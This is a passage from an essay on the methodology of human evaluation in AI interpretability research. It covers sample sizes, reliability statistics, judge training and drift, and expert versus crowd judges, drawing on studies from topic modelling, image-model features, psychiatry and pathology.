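Hoyle and colleagues then gave both tasks to crowd workers, using topics from Wikipedia and *The New York Times*. A neural network called D-VAE did better on the odd-one-out task, while latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a much older statistical method, did better on ratings.

Two topics show how this can happen. A topic made up of stock-market abbreviations like "otc", "6mo" and "nyse" had an average rating of only 1.60 out of 3, yet 77% of the workers found the intruder. They may not have known what the abbreviations meant, but an ordinary word would have stood out among them. A topic from death notices, with words like "condolences", "heartfelt" and "board of directors", had a rating of 2.60, but only 23% found the intruder, barely above the 17% expected by chance. Most of its words are obviously related, which is enough for a good rating,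 but in the odd-one-out task one topic word that looks out of place can attract most of the answers.

Unfamiliar words also affected the comparison. Workers said they knew most of the words over 90% of the time for LDA, but only about 70% of the time for D-VAE. D-VAE's results improved on both tasks when the researchers left out answers from people who didn't know the words, so its topics may be clear to a reader who knows the subject.

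Two tests with right answers can also disagree. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (Prouteau, Lareau and colleagues, March 2026) compared six kinds of topic model on articles from philosophy of science journals. Five philosophy students did the odd-one-out task, and another five did a new task called topic word mixing, in which a judge sees eight words and decides whether they come from one topic or a mix of two. The mixed sets combined especially similar topics, which made the task difficult.

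Of the six methods, Top2Vec did worst on the odd-one-out task, with 69% of answers right, and best on topic word mixing. These results are compatible, since a topic can contain a stray word and still be easy to tell apart from neighbouring topics. But using only one of these tests to measure "interpretability" could have ranked Top2Vec first or last, depending on the test.

Judges can disagree even when a task has a right answer. Pairs of students agreed about equally often on the two tasks (80% and 77%), but Fleiss' kappa was 0.688 for the odd-one-out task and 0.270 for topic word mixing. The mixing task has only two possible answers, so much more of the agreement could have been chance. Prouteau and colleagues also warn that their confidence intervals are too wide for firm conclusions about which method is best.

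They found another source of unfairness in the questions. Students did slightly worse when the intruder was closer in meaning to the topic's words, and some methods got easier intruders than others. The correlation was weak (−0.145), and adjusting for it did not change the ranking, but it could matter more when scores are close. A team that compares two autoencoders with an odd-one-out test should check that the intruders are about equally hard for both.

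### What 30 people per feature can show

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues ran a much larger test of whether image models are easier to understand when they are bigger or trained on more data. They tested 767 features, each a single unit, from nine models. The models had about 7 million to 89 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and were trained on about 1 million to 400 million images.

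For each choice between two new images, participants had eighteen examples to study, nine that activate the feature strongly and nine that activate it weakly. The examples were either photographs or synthetic images that a program had optimised for the feature. Each participant first had to answer a set of practice questions correctly, then answered 40 real questions and five catch trials with obvious answers.

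The researchers excluded people who got more than one catch trial wrong, kept choosing the same position on the screen, or finished too quickly or too slowly. Catch trials alone would not have been enough, because someone who guesses gets at least four out of five right 19% of the time. Of more than 130,000 answers, 76,000 passed all the checks, so they had to collect about 53 answers for every 30 they used. The experiment cost around $12,000. Strict checks make the scores more trustworthy, but they mean the results apply to attentive people who can learn the task.

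With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% on all nine models. Scores didn't improve with model size or the amount of training data, and they were slightly lower for the newest designs than for GoogLeNet, the oldest model in the study. Synthetic images helped people less than photographs did. All nine models are small by current standards, so the study can't rule out an effect at much larger scales.

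For one feature with a score of 80% from 30 people, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/30}$, or 7.3 percentage points. The 95% interval is about plus or minus 14 points, from 66% to 94%. This is slightly too narrow because the 30 answers came from ten pairs of images with three people each. If answers about the same pair have a correlation of 0.2, the interval widens to plus or minus 17 points.

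Two features would have to differ by about 20 points for the difference to be clearly more than noise. Measuring one feature to within 5 points would take about 246 people. This study therefore can't support a ranking of individual features, except the most extreme ones.

The averages for whole models are far more precise. Feature scores had a standard deviation of 15 points in the pilot study, so an average over 84 features per model has a standard error of 1.6 points and an interval of about plus or minus 3. Differences in ability between participants add little error, because at least 63 people contributed to each model's score. The interval for a difference between two models is about plus or minus 4.5 points, so the study could easily have detected the 10-point difference the researchers considered large enough to matter in practice.

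They chose these numbers in advance. A power analysis called for 86 features per model, and they wanted about 30 answers per feature to keep each feature's standard error below 10 points. They settled on 84 features because 30 answers for each comes to 2,520 answers, which is exactly what 63 people give by answering 40 questions each.

By the same figures, a single answer gives little information about a feature. If the 30-person scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, their panel reliability is about 0.79. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives a reliability of about 0.11 for one answer, far below the 0.3 to 0.5 of many ordinary rating tasks. A forced-choice test can therefore require more judges per feature than a good rating scale, but it has a known chance level and its score doesn't depend on how strict the judges are.

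### Easy questions

In the main experiment, the two new images were among those that activate the feature most and least in a huge collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with less extreme images. They first took the strongly activating image from the 99th percentile, which means it activated the feature more than 99% of images do. Scores still fell sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell almost to chance. Scores fell further when the images came from the 95th and 85th percentiles.

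The harder questions would be unfair if a feature responded to one thing at its very strongest and another just below that, because the examples would then be a poor guide to the new images. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activity, which would suggest this, and found none. More likely, people had learned to recognise the extreme cases without understanding what the feature does the rest of the time. Features with high scores in the easy version did not reliably keep them in the harder ones, so the easy version doesn't even identify which features people understand best.

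A score of 80% therefore can't be interpreted without a description of the questions. If the questions are easy, adding judges only gives a more precise measure of performance on easy questions. An easy test can also fail to separate good features from excellent ones. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) replaced the human participants with a program. Its scores were often close to the maximum, which left little room to compare features.

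### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A judge can also pass a test without using the explanation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) showed people two copies of a photograph, each with a plain square patch covering a different part, and asked which copy activates a feature more strongly. Different groups of 50 crowd workers saw different kinds of example images, and one group saw none.

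People who saw examples were right 66% to 68% of the time, depending on the kind of example, while those who saw none were right 60% of the time. People could therefore get more than half of the advantage over guessing without any information about the feature. They could, for instance, assume that features respond to the main object in a picture and pick the copy in which the patch hides less of it. The examples added only about 7 points over the group that saw none, rather than the 17 or so that a comparison with chance would suggest.

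The remedy is to add a group of judges who take the test without the explanation. This is more useful than enlarging the first group, since extra judges can use the same shortcut. For the legal-language feature, the added group would choose which of two texts activates it without being told that it responds to legal language. If they usually pick the lease over the cake recipe anyway, perhaps because it seems more distinctive, that question is a poor test of the explanation.

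Judges may also match new images to the examples by their general appearance. The program that Klindt and colleagues used picks whichever new image looks most similar to one of the examples, without identifying what the feature represents. For early layers of one model, its choices predicted people's choices moderately well, scoring up to 0.71 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This shows that visual similarity is enough to produce part of people's performance, though it doesn't show that people used the same method. Visual similarity may be all there is to understand about a feature that responds to a texture, but success based on it would be weaker evidence that someone has grasped an abstract concept.

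### Does the test measure the right ability?

Researchers often want to know whether explanations help people do something useful, and success on a test may not predict this. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) compared a test with a more realistic task. A simulated AI predicted whether a meal's fat content was above a certain percentage, and explained its answer with either photographs of similar meals or a list of ingredients. The study used explanations of decisions rather than features, but the same problem applies to explanations of features.

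In the test, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. They were right 64% of the time, whether they saw photographs or ingredient lists as explanations. In the realistic task, other people made the decision themselves with the AI's advice, and 65 of them saw explanations. When the AI was wrong, those 65 gave the right answer 63% of the time with photographs but only 48% of the time with ingredient lists. The prediction test did not show this difference, although its sample was not particularly small.

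Opinions were no more reliable. Most people in the prediction test preferred the photographs, while 63% of those in the realistic task preferred the ingredient lists, which had made them worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people have to study the explanations in the prediction test but can ignore them when making a real decision and accept the AI's advice.

A forced-choice score is good evidence that people can tell a feature's strongest inputs from its weakest. If the claim is instead that explanations help engineers find faults in a model, the judges should be engineers who look for known faults, some with the explanations and some without.

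## Does training the judges reduce the number needed?

Training the judges can often reduce the number needed by raising the single-judge reliability $r$ used in the Spearman-Brown formula. If training raises $r$ from 0.4 to 0.6, a panel needs three judges instead of six to reach a reliability of 0.8. The number needed is proportional to $(1-r)/r$, so the same increase in $r$ saves more judges when $r$ starts low. For the same target, raising $r$ from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the panel from 16 judges to six.

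Training can also help when judges divide the features among themselves, because it can make them more equally strict. In the earlier example of 500 features and five judges, the standard error of the average was 0.066, and nearly all of it came from differences in strictness. If training halved the variance between judges, from 0.02 to 0.01, the standard error would fall to 0.049, the same as with ten untrained judges.

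### Codebooks

Content analysts usually train their judges, whom they call coders, with a codebook, a document that defines each category and gives examples and instructions for borderline cases. Krippendorff's textbook and one by the communication researcher Kimberly Neuendorf recommend roughly the following procedure.

The researchers draft a codebook. For the legal-language feature, they might specify that an explanation passes if it fits at least eight of ten texts, that weakly active texts count as much as strongly active ones, and that a news report about a trial is not legal language. The coders study these rules, practise on some material and discuss their disagreements. They then code a pilot sample independently, and the researchers calculate agreement separately for each category. If the coders disagree about insurance letters, the researchers probably need to add a rule about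 them. They revise the codebook and run another pilot with new material.

Once agreement on the pilot material is good enough, the coders start on the real material, again independently and with some overlap. Agreement on this overlap matters more than agreement on the pilot material, which may be high only because the coders have already argued about those texts.

In *Development and preliminary inter-rater reliability of the new PROOF tool*, five people each rated 12 therapy sessions using PROOF, a scale for how faithfully health workers deliver a talking therapy for depression. They used their discussions to improve the scale's wording, and two more trial runs with the revised scale followed. In *Cross-sectional analysis of the reliability and engagement metrics of YouTube videos*, a study of videos about a weight-loss drug, two raters practised on ten videos that were left out of the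 analysis, and later had a kappa of 0.81. Practising on separate videos is sensible, but without a kappa from before the practice we can't tell how much it contributed.

### Expert scores

Psychiatric drug trials have a harder problem because dozens of raters at different hospitals each interview their own patients. The raters usually share few or no patients, and a strict rater in one city can't easily discuss borderline cases with a lenient one in another. The organisers therefore train all the raters to match a common set of expert scores before the trial begins.

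One common scale is the Positive and Negative Syndrome Scale (PANSS), which covers 30 symptoms of schizophrenia. *A rasch model to test the cross-cultural validity* describes how raters qualified to use it in a group of trials. They took a tutorial, watched a recorded interview and scored every item, then received the expert score for each item with a justification. Four or five psychiatrists or psychologists with at least five years' experience of the scale had first rated the interview independently and then set the expert scores. To qualify, a rater needed an intraclass correlation of 0.80 with these scores.

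Raters can change their standards after they qualify, which is called drift. The British trial protocol *Design of the BiRmingham Early Detection In untREated psyChosis Trial (REDIRECT)* therefore included reliability checks on live interviews throughout the study.

*Quantifying rater drift on the HAM-D* (Rothman, Yavorsky and colleagues, 2011) measured drift on the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale, a 17-item scale that many antidepressant trials use. After training, 167 raters scored two recorded interviews, and the researchers compared the results with an assessment 12 months later. The intraclass correlation fell only slightly, from 0.752 to 0.730, which would increase the number of judges needed by about 12%. Agreement with the experts fell from 99.3% to 87%. The two falls aren't directly comparable because the measures are on different scales, but they illustrate the danger that judges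 could all become more lenient together and still agree with each other. Only a comparison with fixed scores would reveal that change.

An interpretability team could check for drift by mixing in features that the judges rated at the start. It should also show the judges features from both methods in random order, because if they rated one method in the first week and the other in the third, drift would look like a difference between the methods.

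### How much does training help?

Interview studies show what problems training could fix. In *Sources of unreliability in depression ratings* (2009), two raters separately interviewed each of 30 patients on the same day and scored them on the Hamilton scale. Independent assessors then reviewed the recordings and the raters' reasons for their scores to find the main cause of each disagreement.

| Cause of disagreement | Share | Equivalent when judging a feature |
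|---|---|---|
| The raters interpreted the same information differently | 39% | Both judges notice the word "shall", but only one thinks it matters |
| They asked different questions and got different information | 30% | The judges see different texts |
| They used different scoring criteria | 27% | Only one judge counts weakly active texts against an explanation |
| They noticed or remembered different things | 4% | One judge overlooks a word that appears in every text |

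A codebook should help most when raters disagree because they apply different criteria, and the experienced raters who had calibrated with each other had significantly fewer disagreements of that kind. The intraclass correlation was 0.93 for these raters, 0.77 for raters who had never used the scale, and 0.55 for experienced raters who had not calibrated. Taken at face value, those figures mean that one calibrated rater would be more reliable than the average of four uncalibrated ones.

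However, each group interviewed only about ten patients. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval runs from about zero to 0.86 for the 0.55, and from 0.76 to 0.98 for the 0.93. The gap between these two groups is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. Novices did better than experienced but uncalibrated raters, which is surprising but could easily be due to chance.

Müller and Wetzel (1998), in *Improvement of inter-rater reliability of PANSS items and subscales*, used recorded interviews to train two groups of psychiatrists, one of 23 and one of 12. After three sessions, agreement with expert scores exceeded a weighted kappa of 0.60 for 80% of the scale's items and 0.40 for 90%. Three sessions were therefore enough for most items, but a few remained unreliable, and reporting only the total score would have hidden them.

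The largest recent study is *Improving the Accuracy and Reliability of Ratings* (Kølbæk, Jensen and colleagues, 2025), in which 110 Danish psychiatric staff, over half of them nurses, scored a recorded interview on the Hamilton scale. They then watched an hour-long introduction and scored five more interviews, each followed by a video that explained the expert scores. A rating counted as accurate if it was within one point of the experts' score on every item and within six points on the total. The share of accurate ratings rose from 43% to 70%.

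The course worked less well for health care workers, physiotherapists, occupational therapists and social workers, only 48% of whom were accurate at the end. Across all the staff, average confidence in their own skill rose from 5 to 8 out of 10, so confident staff were not necessarily accurate. The order of the interviews varied between groups, so the last one was probably not just easier. But the study had no untrained group for comparison, so some of the improvement may have come from practice alone.

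Training has to include doing the task itself. In *Enriched rater training using Internet based technologies* (2006), researchers randomly selected 12 sites in a depression trial and gave six the usual training, with scored videotapes and small-group practice. The other six got an online tutorial, and trainers watched each trainee conduct an interview by video or telephone link. The second group improved more on a written test and in interviewing skill. An earlier pilot, *Development of a standardized training program for the Hamilton Depression Scale* (2003), reported an intraclass correlation of 0.97 after similar training, but it had only nine raters, all from one site, and gave no figure for their reliability beforehand.

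Some of the apparent benefit of training comes from removing people who fail. Kobak, Lipsitz and colleagues (2005), in *A new approach to rater training and certification*, put 46 raters through an online course and a live interview. Those who failed the interview got feedback and up to two more attempts, and three people who failed every time were excluded. Average scores rose from 9.05 to 11.58 on the second attempt. But people who fail a test usually do somewhat better the next time even without feedback, because some of the failures were partly bad luck. Excluding the worst judges is a good way to raise $r$, as long as the paper reports how many were excluded and why.

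People may also ignore their training. Swiss researchers trained medical experts to interview disability claimants about their work in five steps, but few of the experts followed the steps. *The reproducibility of structured functional assessments in a social security setting* reports that agreement was significantly higher in the groups whose interviewers did. The interviewers were not randomly assigned to comply, so those who did may have been more conscientious and might have agreed more anyway.

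The direct evidence about features is thinner, but it suggests that judges' reliability could be improved. The image study by Oikarinen and colleagues found kappas of 0.40 for crowd workers and 0.77 for researchers. If we treat these as single-judge reliabilities, reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes six crowd workers or two researchers. The researchers differed from the crowd workers in motivation and background as well as preparation, so training might close only part of the gap.

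Whether training saves time depends on how many features each judge will rate. The Danish course involved nearly five hours of video, so training three judges would take about 900 minutes. If rating a feature takes a minute, using three trained judges instead of six untrained ones saves three minutes per feature, which would make up for the training time after about 300 features. A half-hour session with the same effect would do so after 30.

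### The DSM-5 field trials

Psychiatric diagnosis shows how much professionals can disagree when they work in their usual way. Before publishing the DSM-5, the fifth edition of its diagnostic manual, the American Psychiatric Association tested some of the diagnoses at eleven centres in the United States and Canada. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) explains that two clinicians independently interviewed the same patient on separate occasions, using their usual methods. The trials aimed for a standard error below 0.1 for each kappa.

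*The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders* lists the low kappa for major depressive disorder, 0.28, among the criticisms of the trials. Kappa for generalized anxiety disorder, another common diagnosis, was 0.20. With a kappa of 0.28, eleven clinicians' verdicts would have to be averaged to reach a reliability of 0.8.

Psychiatrists began arguing about what counts as a good result before the results came out. Helena Kraemer, a statistician who worked on the trials, and her colleagues wrote that a kappa between 0.6 and 0.8 would be cause for celebration, 0.4 to 0.6 was a realistic goal, and 0.2 to 0.4 would be acceptable. They pointed out that doctors in other fields often agree no better when they examine the same patient separately.

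Robert Spitzer, who had led work on the third edition, and two colleagues objected in a 2012 letter, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*. Their own field trial had an overall kappa of 0.66 when different clinicians interviewed the same patients. They concluded that clinicians in ordinary practice can reach at least 0.6, and that anything lower is concerning. The DSM-5 team answered that an overall kappa is hard to interpret when diagnoses differ so much, and that the older figures lacked confidence intervals. It also argued that values between 0.2 and 0.4 might be acceptable for rare disorders.

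That last argument hardly applies to major depression, one of the most common diagnoses in psychiatry. Kraemer and colleagues were right that a standard should account for the agreement doctors achieve elsewhere, but typical agreement can still be too low for the decision that depends on it. In Spitzer's comparison, the two sets of trials also differed in their patients, criteria and sampling, so it's hard to say how much of the gap comes from the clinicians or their preparation.

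The DSM-5 results are especially relevant to interpretability because the clinicians interviewed each patient separately. Having both clinicians watch the same recording would have removed any disagreement caused by asking different questions or by the patient feeling better on the second day. Similarly, two judges who read the same twenty texts will tend to agree more than two who each search for their own. If engineers will later explore features by themselves, agreement on a fixed set of texts overstates how often they will reach the same conclusion.

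### Can training create agreement?

A serious objection to training is that it may teach judges to give the researcher's answers. Suppose the trainer believes that most features represent topics, and every practice example supports this. The judges learn to look for topics, so they all label a feature that is really active on the word "shall" as "legal language". Their agreement has gone up because they now make the same mistake.

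In the earlier example, the variance in one judge's scores was 40% truth, 18% shared errors and 42% errors unique to that judge. If training halves the unique errors, the half it removes may disappear, which is the good case, or turn into shared errors, which is the bad case.

| | Before training | Errors disappear | Errors become shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between two judges | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
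| Truth's share of the variance, one judge | 40% | 51% | 40% |
| Truth's share of the variance, average of ten judges | 64% | 67% | 49% |

Agreement rises in both cases, but it rises more with the harmful training. A team that looked only at agreement would conclude that this training was better and that fewer judges were now needed.

Research on how managers rate employees gives some idea of which case is more likely. *Rater training for performance appraisal* (Woehr and Huffcutt, 1994) reviewed four kinds of training. Rater error training warns people about habits such as leniency, performance dimension training explains the qualities to be rated, and behavioural observation training teaches people to notice and record what happened. The fourth, frame-of-reference training, teaches a shared standard. Trainers explain what good and bad performance look like, have people rate a practice example,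 and tell them which score it should have received and why.

*Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated that review with more than four times as many studies and found that frame-of-reference training improves accuracy. One of the measures that improved most was Borman's differential accuracy, which is how well a judge's ratings of different people follow the pattern of the expert scores on each quality. Training may therefore help judges compare features, since those comparisons depend on getting the pattern right.

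But *Rater training*, an experiment with a more demanding control group, supports the objection. Teaching people the content of the training made them agree more but didn't make them more accurate than the control group. Repeated practice improved accuracy, and feedback on the practice ratings improved it further. The experiment shows that agreement and accuracy can respond differently to the same training, but it is one experiment against a large body of research, so it doesn't show that frame-of-reference training fails in general.

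Another problem is that these studies usually measure accuracy against scores that a few experts agreed on. Kølbæk and colleagues, for example, used the consensus of eight trained raters. If the experts share a mistaken view, training will spread it and raise the accuracy score.

Interpretability researchers are in a better position because they can often check an answer against the model. A judge could read some examples, predict which of several new texts activate the feature, and then see the feature's actual activity on them. This provides the practice and feedback that worked in the experiment, without relying on a senior colleague's opinion. But it works only for claims about when a feature is active, not for judgments such as whether a feature deserves a 3 or a 4 for coherence.

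For ratings like that, researchers can decide that weak examples count, or that "interpretable" means having a single meaning, and the judges have to learn such rules to answer the right question. But the judges should decide for themselves whether a particular feature follows the rules. Practice features should therefore include some where the obvious explanation is wrong and some with no good explanation.

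### Making trained agreement believable

As in content analysis, researchers should measure agreement on different kinds of features that nobody discussed during the judges' training. Judges who have learned to recognise features for legal and medical language may agree on one for cooking but not on one for closing brackets.

Some of the judges should come from outside the team, because the people who wrote the rubric know many things they never put into it. Krippendorff warns that when the designers of a codebook also do the coding, their agreement may come from this unwritten understanding. The raters in the PROOF pilot were members of the research team, which makes sense while a tool is still changing but is weak evidence of how outsiders would use it.

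The most convincing test is to give the written rubric to a second team that has never spoken to the first. Suppose the original judges have a reliability of 0.6 after several meetings, and the second team reaches 0.4 using only the document. Anyone who repeats the study from the published rubric should then plan for six judges rather than three. The difference may come from rules that the first team worked out in conversation and forgot to write down.

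Training also limits what researchers can claim afterwards. Trained judges can still test whether an explanation is right, but they can't show whether ordinary engineers understand the features, because they are no longer a sample of ordinary engineers. A team that wants to make a claim about ordinary engineers should give its judges only the instructions that real users would get, which means it will need more judges.

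## When do the judges have to be experts?

If a feature concerns a specialised subject, such as medicine or contract law, a careful judge who doesn't know the subject may be unable to tell a right explanation from a wrong one. An afternoon of training can teach a judge the rules of a rating task, but it can't teach them the subject.

Judges can have two kinds of expertise. Subject expertise is knowledge of what the feature responds to, such as a lawyer's ability to tell an indemnity clause from a warranty. Interpretability expertise is knowledge of how features behave, including that their strongest examples can be misleading. Few people have both. Suppose a feature responds to the word "shall", but its strongest examples all come from legal texts. A lawyer might look for a point of law that the examples share, while an interpretability researcher might test the feature on the King James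 Bible, where "shall" is also common. A paper that calls its judges experts should say which kind of expertise they have and in what subject.

### How many lay people equal one expert?

In *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) gave Mechanical Turk workers five language tasks that experts had already done. In one task, ten workers rated each of 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for six emotions. The researchers then measured how well the workers' ratings correlated with the average ratings of five experts.

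A single worker's ratings correlated at 0.42 on average with the experts' ratings, compared with 0.58 for another expert's. Averaging four workers' ratings was enough to match an expert. Hogarth's formula for the validity of an average, fitted to the results for one worker and for ten, also predicts that four are needed.

The number of workers needed to match an expert varied widely between emotions. It took two for anger, disgust or sadness, seven for joy and nine for surprise. Ten workers still fell slightly short on fear, for which the formula suggests about 15. We therefore can't assume that four lay people will equal one expert on some other task, such as judging features.

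This comparison assumes the experts are right, but they sometimes make mistakes. In another task, workers read passages containing the word "president" and chose whether it meant the head of a company, of the United States or of another country. Their majority vote differed from the expert label on only one of 177 passages. On that passage, nine of the ten workers rejected the expert label, which wrongly described the Egyptian president as the head of a company. When a lay majority disagrees this strongly with an expert, researchers should recheck the item.

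*Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (Benoit, Conway and colleagues, 2016) gave crowd workers and political scientists a harder task. They read sentences from 18 British party manifestos and decided whether each was about economic policy, social policy or neither. They then rated its position from left to right or from liberal to conservative. Six of the experts all read the same six manifestos, and they were unanimous about the policy area of only 35% of the sentences. Even so, the average positions of whole manifestos were very similar for experts and workers.

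About 15 workers per sentence gave as precise an average as five or six experts, and there was little improvement beyond five workers. These numbers are low because a manifesto has about 1,000 sentences, so even five workers per sentence provide 5,000 ratings. Scoring a single sentence reliably would take more workers.

The study still depended on experts, because workers had to pass a test of sentences on which the experts had all agreed. They needed eight right answers out of ten to start, and the researchers removed anyone whose accuracy later fell below 80%. Since the remaining workers usually agreed with the experts, it isn't surprising that the two groups' averages were similar.

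A second test avoids this problem by using votes rather than expert opinion as the standard. Workers read a European Parliament debate on coal subsidies, in six languages, and scored how far each of 36 speeches supported the subsidies. Their scores perfectly predicted how the speakers voted.

Benoit and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions simple. An existing scheme for coding manifestos has 56 categories, which even experts apply unreliably, and they thought it impossible to explain to a crowd. For features, "mark the texts that contain legal language" is a simple instruction. "Mark the texts that contain an indemnity clause" might work with a definition and some examples. If an explanation takes a textbook chapter's worth of background to understand, the judges need to have that background.

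### Errors that more lay judges can't remove

Benoit and colleagues point out that crowds give the right answer on average only if the workers have no systematic bias. A shared lack of knowledge can cause such a bias. Suppose the typical error that all judges of one kind share is $b$ points, and the typical error unique to each judge is $\sigma$ points. The typical error in the average of $k$ judges is then

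$$\sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}}$$

Adding judges reduces only the second term. When judges rate medical features on a scale from 0 to 100, lay people might have $b = 10$ and $\sigma = 20$, while doctors might have $b = 3$ and $\sigma = 15$.

| Doctors | Typical error of their average | Lay people needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.3 points | 3 |
| 2 | 11.0 points | 19 |
| 3 | 9.2 points | No number is enough |

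In a pilot study that compared lay people with one doctor, three lay people would seem as good as one doctor. But if the team then replaced three doctors with nine lay people, the typical error would rise from 9.2 to 12.0 points, and it would not fall below 10 even with a thousand lay people.

Judges score lower on a forced-choice test when they lack the relevant knowledge, as they did on topics full of unfamiliar words in the study by Hoyle and colleagues. The low score is a fair measure of how well lay people understand the feature, but it isn't evidence that the feature is incoherent.

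When judges rate explanations, their lack of knowledge may raise the score instead, because a wrong explanation can sound convincing. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of a model that predicts protein structure, describes this problem. For example, an explanation might refer to a pattern at one end of a protein, the C-terminus, when the feature is also present at the other end, and lay judges would have no reason to object.

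### Experts disagree too

Subject experts may share fewer errors, but they can still disagree a lot. For *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (2015), Elmore, Longton and colleagues asked 115 American pathologists to diagnose 60 biopsies each, from a set of 240. Three leading specialists had already diagnosed all 240 independently, then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus.

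The pathologists agreed with the consensus 75% of the time. Agreement was 96% for invasive cancer but 48% for atypia, in which cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. The researchers deliberately included many cases of atypia, so overall agreement would probably be higher in everyday practice. They also gave the pathologists no standard definitions, so some of the disagreement may come from pathologists using different criteria, and training could reduce that.

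The specialists were unanimous on only 75% of the biopsies before their discussion. In 17 of the cases they had to discuss, their final diagnosis differed from the most common one among the 115 pathologists, and it isn't obvious which is right. One pathologist might be enough to judge a feature that responds to invasive cancer, but a feature that responds to atypia needs a panel.

Experience can make experts more consistent. In *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of chest X-ray readings, kappa was 0.50 among doctors in their second year after medical school and 0.74 among senior radiologists. If we treat these kappas as single-judge reliabilities, we would need four of the junior doctors or two of the senior radiologists to reach a reliability of 0.8. However, the gap may not be due to experience alone. Doctors with different amounts of training unexpectedly agreed more with each other than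 doctors with the same amount did, which might mean that some groups read harder images.

### Voting or discussion?

Experts who disagree can vote or discuss the case. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods on photographs of the retina, which doctors use to look for damage from diabetes. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 photographs, then discussed every disagreement until they agreed on a grade. Three general ophthalmologists graded the same photographs without discussion. The table shows how many of the moderate or worse cases each found, using the specialists' final grades as the standard.

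| Judges | Cases found |
|---|---|
| One ophthalmologist | 75% to 76% |
| Majority of three ophthalmologists | 84% |
| One retina specialist | 74% to 82% |
| Majority of three retina specialists | 88% |

The specialists' majority vote missed 25 of the 210 cases and graded 22 of those as having no damage. Voting works badly when the evidence is easy to overlook. If only one of three specialists notices a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, the other two can outvote them, but in a discussion that person can point it out. The discussions also revealed that some specialists had used a different rule for a related condition, and led the group to define the grades more precisely.

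This comparison favours discussion, because the grades reached through discussion were the standard. The specialists discussed only the photographs on which they disagreed, so if all three overlooked a bulge, the photograph still counted as healthy. Discussion can also produce a wrong grade when a confident specialist persuades the others.

Interpretability researchers can test the effect of discussion more fairly by asking judges to predict which new texts activate a feature, first alone and then after a discussion, and checking both predictions against the feature's actual activity. To estimate how reliable the verdicts reached after discussion are, researchers need a second group to discuss the same features separately.

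### Does it help to know about neural networks?

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared 10 people who knew about convolutional neural networks, a common type of image model, with 13 who did not. Most of the first group also knew about feature visualisation, which produces synthetic images that strongly activate a feature. As in the later study by Zimmermann and colleagues, everyone chose which of two photographs activates a feature. The researchers told the lay people that their task was to find a computer program's "favorite" images, and everyone learned the right answer after each choice.

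The two groups' scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.44). With groups this small, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, or about 6 points if scores within each group had a standard deviation of 5 points. The result makes a very large advantage for experts unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a small one.

The same 23 people were enough to show that photographs are more helpful examples than synthetic images. In the version with the most examples, people were right 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic images. Everyone did the task with both, so differences in ability between people largely cancelled out. Dividing the experts further by experience was much less informative because some subgroups contained only one person. With synthetic images, scores rose with experience in this experiment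 but fell in an earlier one.

Borowski and colleagues suggest that future studies could use larger groups of lay people, as Zimmermann and colleagues later did. That is reasonable for this task, because the photographs showed mostly familiar things and the instructions were easy to explain. The result doesn't show that lay people could judge features that respond to tumours.

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, studied explanations of a model's decisions, not its features. People saw a photograph and an image classifier's label for it, and decided whether the label was right. Some also saw a heatmap of the parts that mattered most to the classifier, and others saw the three most similar training photographs with the same label. The study had 320 lay participants, about half of whom judged everyday images, and 11 experts (PhD students and postdoctoral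 researchers in machine learning). The table shows their accuracy on the everyday images.

| Explanation | Lay people | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 72.6% | 68.0% (5 people) |
| Similar photographs | 76.1% | 76.7% (6 people) |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that similar photographs were significantly more useful to the experts. But the difference of 8.7 points has a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 19, allowing for unequal variances, so the experts' results are compatible with no difference and with a much larger one than among lay people.

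The experts with similar photographs also had more consistent scores, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points compared with 8.7 for those with heatmaps. This is weak evidence too, since each expert answered only 30 questions, and chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 8 points. With a standard deviation of 8 points, a study would need about 14 experts per group to reliably detect a difference of 8.7 points, and more than 80 to detect the 3.5-point difference found among lay people.

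Subject knowledge seemed to matter more in this study. With everyday images, lay people who saw the classifier's confidence, with or without a heatmap, were more accurate than the classifier alone. With dog breeds, they were right about 76% of the time, compared with 81% for the classifier alone. Nguyen and colleagues think this is because most participants knew little about breeds.

Showing lay judges similar photographs of dogs with the same label raised their accuracy to 83%, so good reference material can partly make up for missing knowledge. However, when the researchers altered the dog photographs to fool the classifier, the similar photographs made people more likely to accept its wrong labels. A lay judge may know too little about a breed to notice that the examples show a slightly different dog.

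### Specialists who judge features

In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), five medical experts judged features from a model that searches medical texts. They read explanations of 30 features and rated, from 1 to 4, whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Their average ratings were correct for 27 of the 30 passages.

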